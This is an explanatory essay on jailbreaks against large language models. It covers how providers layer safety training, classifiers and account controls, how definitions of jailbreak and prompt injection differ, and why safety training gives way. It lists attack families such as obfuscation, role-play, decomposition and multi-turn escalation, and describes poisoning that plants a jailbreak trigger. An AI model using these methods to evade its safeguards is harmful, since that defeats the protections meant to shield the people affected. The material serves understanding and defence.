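# Jailbreaks against large language models: what the term covers and why inputs are screened before the model sees them

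## How a deployed language model is protected

A jailbreak is an input written to get past an AI provider's safeguards and obtain behaviour that those safeguards restrict. The targets are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Providers publish policies on what their systems must not produce, such as working malware. They enforce these policies by training the model to refuse, running separate programs that check its inputs and outputs, and deciding who may use it. A jailbreak succeeds only if the restricted behaviour results. Researchers and companies define the term differently, but this core meaning recurs.

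### Where the word comes from

The word "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. On Unix, an operating system from 1969, an administrator can confine a user to one part of the disk, so that the user's own folder looks like the top of the whole file system. Programmers called this confinement a jail, according to an O'Reilly guide to iPhone hacking. The iPhone ran a stripped-down relative of Unix, and jailbreaking it removed two restrictions that Apple had placed on the early phones: the owner could not write to the part of the storage that held the operating system, and the phone would not run programs from the other part.

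The verb "jailbreak" had reached the business press by October 2007, when Fortune's *iPhone Apps Reinstated, iPod Touch Hacked* (2007) reported on programmers getting around an Apple update that had removed unauthorised programs from people's phones. Three years later the US government exempted the practice from its ban on breaking copyright locks, and the notice in the Federal Register (2010) gives "jailbreaking" as the colloquial name.

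OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and people began to talk of "jailbreaking" it almost at once. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early academic study of why safety training fails, reports that jailbreaks for the chatbot spread on social media from its first release. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) finds no single well-documented event that began the practice. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, described the term as a homage to iPhone jailbreaking and reported on a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked.

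Jailbreaking a chatbot is only loosely analogous to jailbreaking a phone. Jailbreaking a phone changes its software, and the change lasts until an update undoes it. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through its ordinary interface does not change anything on the provider's servers, so the next user gets the same model with the same restrictions. The attacker gets one or more answers within a conversation and a technique that may work again.

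### What the model does with its input

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Anything meant to influence the answer at that point has to be in the sequence, including the user's latest message, earlier turns of the conversation, uploaded files and web pages the application has fetched.

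The system prompt is a block of text that the provider or application builder places before the conversation to set the model's role and limits. A bank might use it to keep its assistant on the subject of the bank's products. Users do not normally see the system prompt, but it need not be secret. In a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic mentions that it publishes its system prompts and does not treat their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk. Special markers separate the system prompt from the user's words, but the model receives both as tokens. Any priority the model gives the system prompt comes from training that rewarded doing so.

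Refusals also come from training. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the model at the end of this stage as having broad capabilities and no built-in safety protocols. Further training then shapes how the model responds, and the part that teaches the model itself to refuse restricted requests is called safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers assemble example conversations, including dangerous requests followed by refusals, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question, and their preferences become a reward signal for the next round of training. Developers increasingly use another AI system to supply some of that feedback, based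 on written principles.

Safety training makes a refusal the likely continuation of certain kinds of text, rather than giving the model a list of forbidden topics to look up. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capability intact. A model that declines to write malicious software still has whatever it learned about malicious software from its training data, and a request phrased unlike the safety training examples may draw that out. Developers can train against each new phrasing as they find it, but too much of this training makes the model decline legitimate requests, such as ordinary medical questions, a problem usually called over-refusal.

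### One request on its way through a service

Someone who wants working ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for their return, might first ask a language model for it outright (the plain request), then ask again in wording that hides the purpose (the disguised request). An administrator at a hospital where ransomware has just locked the machines might ask what the program did to the files and how to get them back. The administrator's request shares most of its vocabulary with the plain request, but the disguised request may use none of those shared words.

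A provider has to distinguish prohibited requests from benign ones. Its policy usually defines the two clearly enough, but it is difficult to tell from the text of a request which kind it is. For Fable 5, for example, Anthropic lists ransomware as a prohibited use, and incident response and the analysis of existing malware as benign uses.

Providers apply the first safeguard before a user types anything, by deciding who gets an account, which model the account can reach and under what restrictions. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products that Anthropic released in June 2026, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. An attacker with an ordinary account therefore faces stronger safeguards than a vetted security team does.

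A guardrail is a safeguard, separate from the model's own trained refusals, that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. When a request arrives, an input-side guardrail can stop it before the main model answers. This guardrail is commonly a classifier, a smaller AI system that scores text against the provider's policy. It should block the plain request and allow the administrator's request, but it might also allow the disguised one. What the user sees after a block depends on the service. With Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

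If a prompt passes the input screen, the main model receives it together with the system prompt and the rest of the conversation, and may refuse because of its safety training. If the model complies, an output-side guardrail can check the answer before the user receives it, or check it during delivery and cut it off partway. Some of these guardrails check only the answer, while others also consider the request that led to it.

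Providers continue to review conversations after they end, when time matters less and they can use slower, more thorough tools. In its safeguards plan for models under its ASL-3 standard (a tier of stricter protections), Anthropic pairs real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. Providers can also find patterns in logs that no single request shows, such as one account submitting forty variants of the same question in an afternoon. Staff can examine flagged cases by hand, but this is slow and raises privacy concerns. OpenAI told Metz in 2023 that it would warn or suspend people who kept submitting prompts that violated its policies, and might ban them. The Frontier Model Forum lists escalation to law enforcement for severe cases.

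If a provider reviews a conversation only after the attacker has copied ransomware from it, the provider cannot take the code back. It can still close the account and use examples found in the review to train the next version of the input check.

Different parties control these stages. The model developer controls safety training and, on its own service, usually the guardrails, logs and accounts as well. A company that builds an application on the model writes the system prompt, chooses which documents and tools the model can reach, and may add its own guardrails. The user controls the message and attachments, and can always try again. The fourth party is the author of a web page, email or shared file that the application feeds to the model. This author may have no account and no dealings with the provider, yet their text enters the same sequence of tokens as everyone else's. Attacks by this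 route are usually called prompt injection.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training has produced, anyone can download them, and whoever runs a copy decides whether it has any guardrails. The weights still carry the effects of safety training, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can rapidly undo it.

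### Two kinds of error

A check produces a false positive when it blocks a legitimate request and a false negative when it lets a restricted one through. The invented counts below describe an input-side guardrail over one day, with 100 attempts to obtain restricted behaviour among 10,000 legitimate requests.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to obtain restricted behaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
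| Legitimate requests | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that the guardrail misses, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Because legitimate requests are so much more common than jailbreak attempts, they make up more than half of everything the guardrail blocked (100 of 190), and the hospital administrator's request could be one of them.

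The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the restricted behaviour, and it cannot be calculated from the table alone. Suppose that of the ten attempts that passed the input check, the model refused six and an output check stopped one. Three succeeded, so the attack success rate of the whole service is 3%, although its input check missed 10%. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which of these rates each test measured.

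Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies with experiments of its own, argue that an attack success rate depends on the target model, the settings of both attack and defence, the sample of requests and the method of judging the answers, so it is not a fixed property of an attack or a defence. They also point out that a low rate does not always mean a safeguard worked. Sometimes the model fails to carry out the altered request because it does not understand it, though a better model would.

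Providers can lower a classifier's blocking threshold to catch more harmful requests, but it then blocks more harmless ones too. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology, it launched the model with almost all queries blocked, and it explained in a later post on those safeguards that it had accepted that legitimate researchers would find this frustrating. After outside researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic said that a retrained classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Whether Anthropic struck the right balance is debatable, but some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable as long as the classifier can't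 distinguish the plain request from the administrator's request.

### The usual attacker

Most discussions of jailbreaks assume an attacker who has the same access as any customer and sees only the service's replies. Hong and colleagues call this black-box access. Gray-box attackers also get limited information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to its words. White-box attackers have the model's parameters and architecture, as does anyone who has downloaded a model with published weights.

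An attacker with only black-box access can still try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if *p* is 3%, fifty attempts give about a 78% chance. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance. A technique that a guardrail recognises may fail every time, while a patient attacker learns from each refusal and adjusts. If a notice says that a classifier blocked the request, the attacker also learns which safeguard to work on next. However, each attempt leaves an entry in a log, and the provider may close the account before the attacker has made all fifty.

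## What counts as a jailbreak, and how it differs from prompt injection

Almost everyone would call the disguised request for ransomware a jailbreak if it works. People disagree when the model refuses, when the words come from a web page instead of the user, or when the user doesn't know that the answer is off limits. Researchers, standards bodies and AI companies define the term differently, and their definitions determine what a published attack success rate counts and what a guardrail is trained to block.

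### The parts of the idea

A jailbreak has to bypass a safeguard, so a prompt that gets a model without any safeguards to write malware is not a jailbreak. Definitions differ on whether the safeguard must be the model's safety training or can also be a guardrail.

For an attack to count as a jailbreak, the safeguard must also restrict the behaviour the attacker wants, and the provider decides what to restrict. Anthropic, for example, blocks Fable 5 from helping with penetration testing, in which testers break into a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic expects to keep this block until it has better ways to limit access to trusted people. A tester who rewords a request until Fable 5 helps has jailbroken it, but getting the same help from a model whose provider allows it would not be a jailbreak.

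In a jailbreak, the attacker works through the model's input. Retraining the model or stealing the password to a less restricted account can also get restricted behaviour, but most people would not call these jailbreaks.

Most definitions also require intent to get round the safeguard, but not intent to do harm. The penetration tester may have a signed contract and good motives and still meet this requirement. Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. Their submissions count as jailbreaks even though the researchers are trying to help.

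The last element is the result. In ordinary speech, "a jailbreak" can mean an attempt, a technique or a successful outcome, so two people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was a jailbreak.

### Six definitions compared

*Jailbroken*, by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, gives the most formal definition. It starts with a prompt *P* that asks for a restricted behaviour, meaning one that the model's safety training taught it to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt *P′* to try to get an on-topic answer to *P*. The attacker has only a chat interface and cannot change the system prompt or earlier messages, but can choose each new *P′* after seeing the model's reply to the last one. The attempt is a jailbreak attack whether or not it works. The paper classifies the outcome separately as a refusal, an on-topic answer, or something unclear, such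 as a misunderstanding of the request.

The original prompt serves as a control. If the model refuses *P* and answers *P′*, the modification made the difference. For their larger test set, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt therefore kept only prompts that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer. *P* itself is therefore not a jailbreak attack, even if the model happens to answer it. The definition also covers only the model's own training. Wei and colleagues mention input and output filters as another kind of protection, but do not include them in their definition of a restricted behaviour.

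The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs. The attack must be intentional and come from the system's main user, which excludes text planted by third parties. The definition is less clear on whether evading a separate classifier counts. The surrounding discussion concerns "model-level defenses", while a broader term in the same glossary, misuse enablement, covers circumventing any technical restriction that the system's owner has imposed.

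In *AILuminate Security*, a paper from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) quote a draft update of ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms and concepts. The draft describes prompt injection attacks as using the contents of an input to produce unintended outputs and so get round limitations, constraints or filters in the system's design. When a user supplies such an input, people often call this jailbreaking. Goel and colleagues adopt this framing for their benchmark but define jailbreaking more narrowly, requiring that the user intend to circumvent *safety* constraints and obtain restricted behaviour.

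The difference matters in trivial cases. If a customer talks a bank's assistant into writing a limerick, the assistant has done something its developers did not intend, which seems to be enough for a jailbreak under the draft's wording. It is not a jailbreak under the MLCommons definition, because a limit on the subjects the assistant will discuss is hardly a safety constraint.

Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards and unblock behaviours the company wants to prevent. It counts safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring among those safeguards. Hong and colleagues give the broadest definition, in which a jailbreak prompt attempts to violate either a system's guardrails or its instruction hierarchy, meaning the order of priority among instructions from different parties. They use "guardrails" loosely, to include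 policies and system messages as well as filters and classifiers.

| Source | What the attacker circumvents | Whose input | Requires intent? | Requires success? | Counts an external classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbroken* | Safety training | The user's | Yes | No | No |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Restrictions on model outputs | The main user's | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Draft ISO/IEC 22989 | Limitations, constraints or filters in the design | The user's | Implied by "attack" | Implied | Yes |
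| Goel and colleagues (MLCommons) | Safety constraints | The user's | Yes | No | Implied |
| Anthropic | Any of the provider's safeguards | Not specified | Implied | Implied | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Guardrails or the instruction hierarchy | Not specified | Yes | No | Yes |

Four of the six count an attempt as a jailbreak whether or not it works. This is the more practical choice, because an attack success rate needs the failures in its denominator. If only successes counted, the rate would always be 100%. A prompt that worked in March but failed in April, after the provider retrained its classifier, would also stop being a jailbreak even though its wording hadn't changed.

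Intent is harder to handle because nobody can determine it with certainty from the text of a prompt. Benchmarks avoid this problem because the testers create the attacks themselves. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes jailbreak attempts as deliberate efforts by users, and its testers produce them by applying known attacks to prompts that ask for hazardous content, then score the responses. A provider watching live traffic has to infer from an odd request what the person was trying to do.

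The disagreement over classifiers partly reflects how services have changed. In 2023, when *Jailbroken* appeared, most academic tests concerned a model's own refusals. Providers now put much of their protection outside the model. If a provider relied entirely on a classifier to stop some kind of request and never trained the model to refuse it, getting past the classifier would not count as a jailbreak in the strict 2023 sense. That result makes little sense for anyone studying guardrails, and the broader definitions avoid it.

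### The quarrel over prompt injection

Simon Willison, an independent software developer and researcher, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that applications built on language models have the same weakness, because they mix trusted instructions with untrusted text and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison (2026) reports that Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have again found that models cannot separate privileged text from a user's input.

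*Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) distinguishes the two attacks, and the blogger Maxime reproduces the two definitions in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to a prompt that the application's developer wrote, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. Willison adds that there is no prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

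Whether a jailbreak succeeds does not depend on this test. Someone can load a safety-trained model with no application and no system prompt, type a disguised request, and get a restricted answer without overriding any developer's instructions. The experiments in *Jailbroken* come close to this situation. The system prompt for OpenAI's models told them only to be helpful assistants, so the rule against harmful requests that the attacks broke came from training. If jailbreaks can work with nothing to inject into, it is hard to see how jailbreaking could be a kind of injection in Willison's sense.

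He also has a practical reason for insisting. Many developers hear "prompt injection", think of people tricking a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm, and conclude that it embarrasses the model vendor but doesn't affect them. They then connect a model to a customer's email. If an application can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out, anyone who gets instructions into that text could steal the data, however well the model refuses questions about napalm.

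The opposing view groups the two kinds of attack by the mechanism they share, since in both somebody puts words into the model's input that lead it to do what it should not. Goel and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as the general mechanism and jailbreaking as the special case in which the aim is to get round a safety policy. The input may come from a user or from outside, in a retrieved document, a tool's output or an image, and it may change the model's task, its context or the policy it follows. A tester can then put every attack under one heading without deciding whether each one exploited the joining of two texts or a gap in training.

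OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its rankings of software security flaws, also classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which it ranks first among risks for language model applications. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, its entry on the flaw, says that prompt injection occurs whenever a user's prompt alters the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This definition doesn't require any mixing of texts or bad intent. The security company FireTail quotes OWASP's classification in its explainer *Prompt Injection* (2025) and complains that people use the two terms interchangeably.

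OWASP defines jailbreaking as making a model "disregard its safety protocols entirely". Read literally, this excludes failed attempts and any prompt that produces working ransomware but leaves the model refusing everything else. OWASP probably meant to describe a typical jailbreak, not to exclude partial ones. The same entry, published in Japanese as *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection but recommends different remedies for the two, to be carried out by different people. Developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and in how they handle input, but preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

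Willison's test could cover too much. Nearly every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, so nearly every user message is untrusted text joined to trusted text. If the joining alone were enough, nearly every jailbreak of a commercial chatbot would be a prompt injection. To keep the two distinct, the test has to require that an injection *exploit* the joining, which is the verb Vassilev and colleagues use in their glossary. Under their wording, the disguised request for ransomware does not become an injection just because a system prompt precedes it.

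NIST has changed how it classifies jailbreaks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note on an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, Willison objected that it classed jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under the broader heading of direct prompting attacks, with neither containing the other, although its index still lists this broader category as "Prompt Injection".

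Schulhoff (2024) has moved in the same direction. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, he writes that he had always considered jailbreaking the subset of prompt injection that breaks a company's terms of service, until a conversation on X changed his mind. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* names Willison as one of the people in that conversation. Wang (2024), in *Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, instead treats injection as a technique and jailbreaking as one of the goals it can serve. Wang proposed this distinction after a reader mistook a paper on jailbreak defence for one on prompt injection. It would explain why the two often appear in the same attack, but it fits poorly with jailbreaks that use no injection.

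Meanwhile, a narrower sense of "prompt injection" has become common in industry. Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who defined it in October 2025 as attackers hiding malicious instructions in websites, emails or other sources. A Google paper on AI agent security, which Willison reviews, uses nearly the same wording. Neither definition covers a user who attacks an application directly, as in Willison's favourite example. In that example, from his collection of posts *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), the user of a translation app types an instruction that makes it write like a pirate instead of translating into French.

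Willison has the better argument on the main point, that jailbreaks and prompt injection are separate categories. The case for a single category rests on the fact that all these attacks arrive as text, which says little about them because a language model receives everything as tokens. The distinction matters a great deal for a guardrail. "Forward this to the accounts department" is harmless when the user types it but an attack when a stranger has hidden it in an email, so a guardrail needs information about where the sentence came from to recognise the attack. The source matters much less for a disguised request for ransomware, which the provider would want to stop whoever wrote it.

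### Who wrote the input, and whose rule it breaks

Much of the confusion clears up once two questions are separated: who wrote the input, and whose rule does it break?

| | It breaks the provider's policy | It overrides the developer's or user's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **The user wrote it** | Jailbreak. A user disguises a request for ransomware. | Direct prompt injection. A user makes a translation app write like a pirate. |
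| **A third party wrote it** | Jailbreak and indirect prompt injection. Text on a web page carries a disguised request that makes a coding assistant write malware. | Indirect prompt injection. Hidden text in a CV makes a recruiter's assistant recommend the applicant. |

The lower left cell is contested. NIST, MLCommons and the ISO draft all reserve "jailbreak" for the user's own input, so under their definitions the malware request on the web page is only a prompt injection. But the page's author, like the user in the cell above, worded a request so that the provider's safeguards fail to stop it. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, notes that the two categories overlap because planted content can use the framing of a jailbreak. It seems more sensible to call such an input both a jailbreak and a prompt injection than to rename a technique according to who typed it.

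A user can also break two rules at once. The bank's customer might override the instruction to stick to banking in order to get malware, and that input belongs in both cells of the top row.

### Cases that test the definitions

Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is one of the oldest tricks, and many people call it a jailbreak. Anthropic, which publishes its own system prompts, puts the word in quotation marks for this case and declares it out of scope, since no safeguard restricts the behaviour. But Vassilev and colleagues note that companies may regard prompts as commercial secrets, and that in some tests researchers recovered more than 60% of them with a small set of fixed queries. NIST gives the attack a separate name, prompt extraction. Suppose the bank has told its assistant to keep its instructions confidential, and the model's provider does not care either way. A customer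 who extracts them has broken the bank's rule but not the provider's, so this is a direct prompt injection.

Hidden instructions in a document are usually a prompt injection but not a jailbreak. In 2023 Riley Goodside gave GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, a picture that looked like a blank white square but contained hidden text. When he asked what the picture said, the model replied that it did not know and mentioned a sale at a cosmetics shop. This was a prompt injection because the model followed the picture's author instead of its user. It was not a jailbreak, because no provider prohibits talk of sales. It would have been both if the hidden text had been written to make the model produce ransomware.

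Requests framed as fiction are harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues list role-play among the techniques that attackers use, but a novelist might also ask a model to speak as a ruthless hacker. If the novelist wants menacing dialogue, they are not asking for anything the provider restricts. If an attacker invents a novel as a cover and asks for the hacker's complete program, the request is a jailbreak. The case in between is a sincere novelist who wants working code for realism. Under a definition that requires intent to get around restrictions, this request is not a jailbreak, but the code could still encrypt a hospital's files. The provider has to stop the request because the code is restricted, and does not need to determine the writer's motive.

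Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing. Hong and colleagues list this as malicious fine-tuning in their taxonomy of jailbreak techniques. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, call it fine-tuning circumvention and treat it separately because it requires control of the model, not just the ability to send it queries. NIST's division is more useful here because an input-side guardrail on someone else's service doesn't receive the prompts sent to the retrained model, even a plainly worded request for ransomware.

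An attacker can also combine an attack on training with a jailbreak prompt. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker can use data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, to plant a trigger phrase that later works as a jailbreak. A prompt containing that phrase is a jailbreak by almost any definition, although a guardrail might detect nothing in it except an odd choice of words.

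Users can also get prohibited output without trying to. Suppose a student revising for an exam asks how a famous piece of malware spread, and the model adds working code that the provider's policy prohibits. The provider will want to know about this failure, but the student did not try to get past a safeguard, so the definitions from *Jailbroken*, NIST, MLCommons and Hong and colleagues exclude the case. OWASP's broad definition of prompt injection might include it, because the student's prompt altered the output in an unintended way. This is a good reason not to use that definition for counting attacks, since a provider could end up counting ordinary customers as attackers.

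### The main types of attack

Attackers rarely use one technique on its own, and Hong and colleagues therefore give each published method every label that fits. The main types are these:

- obfuscation, which changes how a request is written, for example its encoding or its language;
- substitution, which replaces sensitive words with less conspicuous ones;
- decomposition, which divides a request into parts that look harmless;
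- intent concealment, which supplies a pretext such as scholarship or fiction;
- role-play, which has the model answer as a character;
- refusal suppression, which targets the model's habit of declining;
- multi-turn attacks, which spread the request over a conversation and may escalate gradually;
- optimisation attacks, which search for effective wording automatically;
- model-assisted attacks, in which another language model writes or refines the prompts;
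- decoding attacks, which exploit the settings that govern how the software picks tokens;
- image attacks, which put some or all of the request into a picture, for models that accept them.

The list describes the form of an input, not its purpose. People often translate text, write in code and ask for role-play for harmless reasons, so the presence of one of these techniques can suggest that an input is a jailbreak but does not prove it.

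### The working definition, and what it changes for a labeller

From here on, a jailbreak is an input written to get past a provider's safeguards, including guardrails outside the model, and obtain behaviour they restrict. Anyone can write one, and a failed attempt still counts, but a jailbreak is successful only if it obtains the restricted behaviour. Prompt injection means instructions placed in a model's input that override what the developer or user asked for, often hidden in third-party content. The two can overlap. The term "prompt attack" covers both, along with any other attempt to change a model's behaviour through the text, files or images it reads.

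These choices affect how people label a guardrail's training data. If the only labels are "jailbreak" and "benign", neither fits the plain request for ransomware. It is not a jailbreak, because its author made no effort to get past a safeguard, but labelling it benign would teach the guardrail to let it through. Labellers need to record whether an input asks for restricted behaviour separately from whether it tries to evade a safeguard, and they need another label for injection.

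| Input | Asks for restricted behaviour | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request for ransomware | Yes | No | No |
| The disguised request for ransomware | Yes | Yes | No |
| The hospital administrator's question | No | No | No |
| Hidden text in a CV that asks for a recommendation | No | No | Yes |
| A disguised request for malware on a web page that a coding assistant reads | Yes | Yes | Yes |

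Because the definition does not require an attack to succeed, the labeller can ignore how any particular model responded to the input. This suits an input-side guardrail, which must classify the input before the model responds. If the labels depended on success, an attack that one strong model refused would enter the training data as benign, and the guardrail would learn to pass it on to weaker models that might comply.

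Whether a passage is an injection depends on its context as well as its content. The text in the CV is an attack because of where it appears and what the recruiter asked for, so a labeller who sees only that text can't tell that it is an attack. The data must therefore record the source of each passage and the instructions the model was given. Hong and colleagues keep part of this context in their collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts, which pairs each user prompt with a system prompt. They assembled the collection from 48 sources, so a developer who trains on such data should check what each source meant by "jailbreak" before trusting its labels.

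Some labels do not carry over from one provider to another. Anthropic considers an attempt to extract the system prompt harmless, but a company that sells an application may consider it theft of a trade secret. A request for help with penetration testing may be forbidden on one service and routine on another. A guardrail trained on another company's labels enforces that company's policy, at least until someone relabels the examples where the two policies differ.

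## Whether a jailbreak is an alignment failure

If the disguised request gets ransomware out of a model, the provider has to decide what went wrong. The model's training may have failed, since a well-trained model would have refused however the attacker worded the request. Or the training may have been fine and a criminal abused a working product, which calls for better security. AI researchers call the first problem a failure of alignment. A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves according to the norms its developers chose, usually some version of being helpful, honest and harmless. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) defines alignment by behaviour alone, which avoids the question of whether a language model has values.

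### The argument that it is

The case for calling every successful jailbreak an alignment failure is short:

1. An aligned model would not produce the restricted behaviour in response to any input.
2. In a successful jailbreak, the model produces that behaviour in response to an input.
3. So the model was not aligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second looks true by definition, but the argument assumes that an aligned model would decline everything a provider restricts. Providers also restrict requests that an aligned model would answer. Fable 5, for example, launched with a near-total block on biology. Someone who got a harmless biology question past that block would have jailbroken the service, but the model's correct answer would not be evidence of bad alignment. The argument therefore works only for behaviour that the model itself should have refused.

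The argument above also assumes that "aligned" means aligned with the developer's norms, including the norm against helping criminals. It needs this assumption because a model aligned perfectly with its user would write ransomware for a criminal on the first request. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that, for future systems with general intelligence, many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle alignment need not have this effect.

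That leaves the words "any input", on which the first premise depends.

### Ordinary inputs and the worst input

A model can behave well on the inputs it usually gets and badly on the worst input anyone could write. Its average-case failure rate is the probability of a harmful answer to an input drawn at random from ordinary traffic. Its worst-case failure rate is the highest probability of a harmful answer that any single input can produce. If a model always fails on one prompt in ten million and never on the others, its average-case rate is 0.00001% and its worst-case rate is 100%.

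Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, call good behaviour on worst-case inputs "adversarial alignment". Under their formal definition, an input *X* causes harm if the probability that the model's answer is toxic exceeds some threshold ε. The definition needs a threshold because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every token, so almost any text could appear by chance. No language model could satisfy a literal reading of the first premise.

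Carlini and colleagues then tried to measure the property. They ran two existing automated text attacks against Vicuna, a chatbot whose training discouraged toxic output, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases on GPT-2, an older model that is easier to attack, and used brute force to confirm that each case had a solution. The better attack solved 11.1% of them, and only 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Since both attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, their low success rates against Vicuna don't show that it was robust.

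Carlini and colleagues tested open models that accept images, and their attacks through images succeeded every time. They conjectured that stronger text attacks would do the same to text-only models. A year later, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) listed automated text attacks among the known weaknesses of aligned models.

The first premise therefore requires worst-case alignment. Alignment can be defined that way, but then no current language model is aligned, and the term no longer separates a model that refuses nearly every plain request for malware from one that refuses none. Average-case and worst-case alignment should each have a name, because average-case behaviour determines what most customers experience, while attackers look for the worst case and share what they find. Carlini and colleagues also point out that if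 a sufficiently advanced system could threaten humanity, a single successful attack on it would be devastating.

### Why safety training gives way

According to all the main explanations, jailbreaks work because of how developers train models, which is a reason to count them as alignment failures.

*Jailbroken* proposes two. Under competing objectives, developers train one model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker writes a request on which these aims conflict. The conflict is already present in the formula for training InstructGPT, an OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds. In words, training maximises

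reward for preferred answers − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. Safety enters through the reward. The other terms hold the model close to what it learned before safety training, so even during that training some safety is traded away. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt conclude that a larger model or more data won't remove the conflict, because it comes from the objective.

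Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's first stage of training covers many more languages, formats and codes than its safety training. If a request comes in a form that only the first stage covered, the model can understand it without having learned to refuse it. Greater capability can make this worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand requests in one common encoding, but GPT-4 could, and it answered some of the harmful ones.

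Training against a known attack can also teach a model to refuse any prompt in the same form, even a harmless one. Claude v1.3 seems to have learned this, since it refused every harmful request presented as role-play but also refused a harmless question presented the same way. It remained vulnerable to other forms of attack.

The evidence for these two explanations is suggestive but indirect. Wei and colleagues based attacks on each explanation and then reversed the key element. In one comparison, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero. However, they could not examine the training data or inner workings of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the specific reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attempts to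 test mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

Qi and colleagues worked with open models, which let them measure where in an answer safety training has its effect. They compared aligned models with the same models before alignment, using harmful requests for which they already had harmful answers. At each token of the answer they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

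D = Σ *p*(*v*) × ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability that the aligned model gives to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the unaligned model's probability, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose an answer can begin only with a refusal or with compliance. If the aligned model gives the refusal 95% and the unaligned model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.65. If both models give the same probabilities twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the divergence is zero, so safety training has had no effect at that position.

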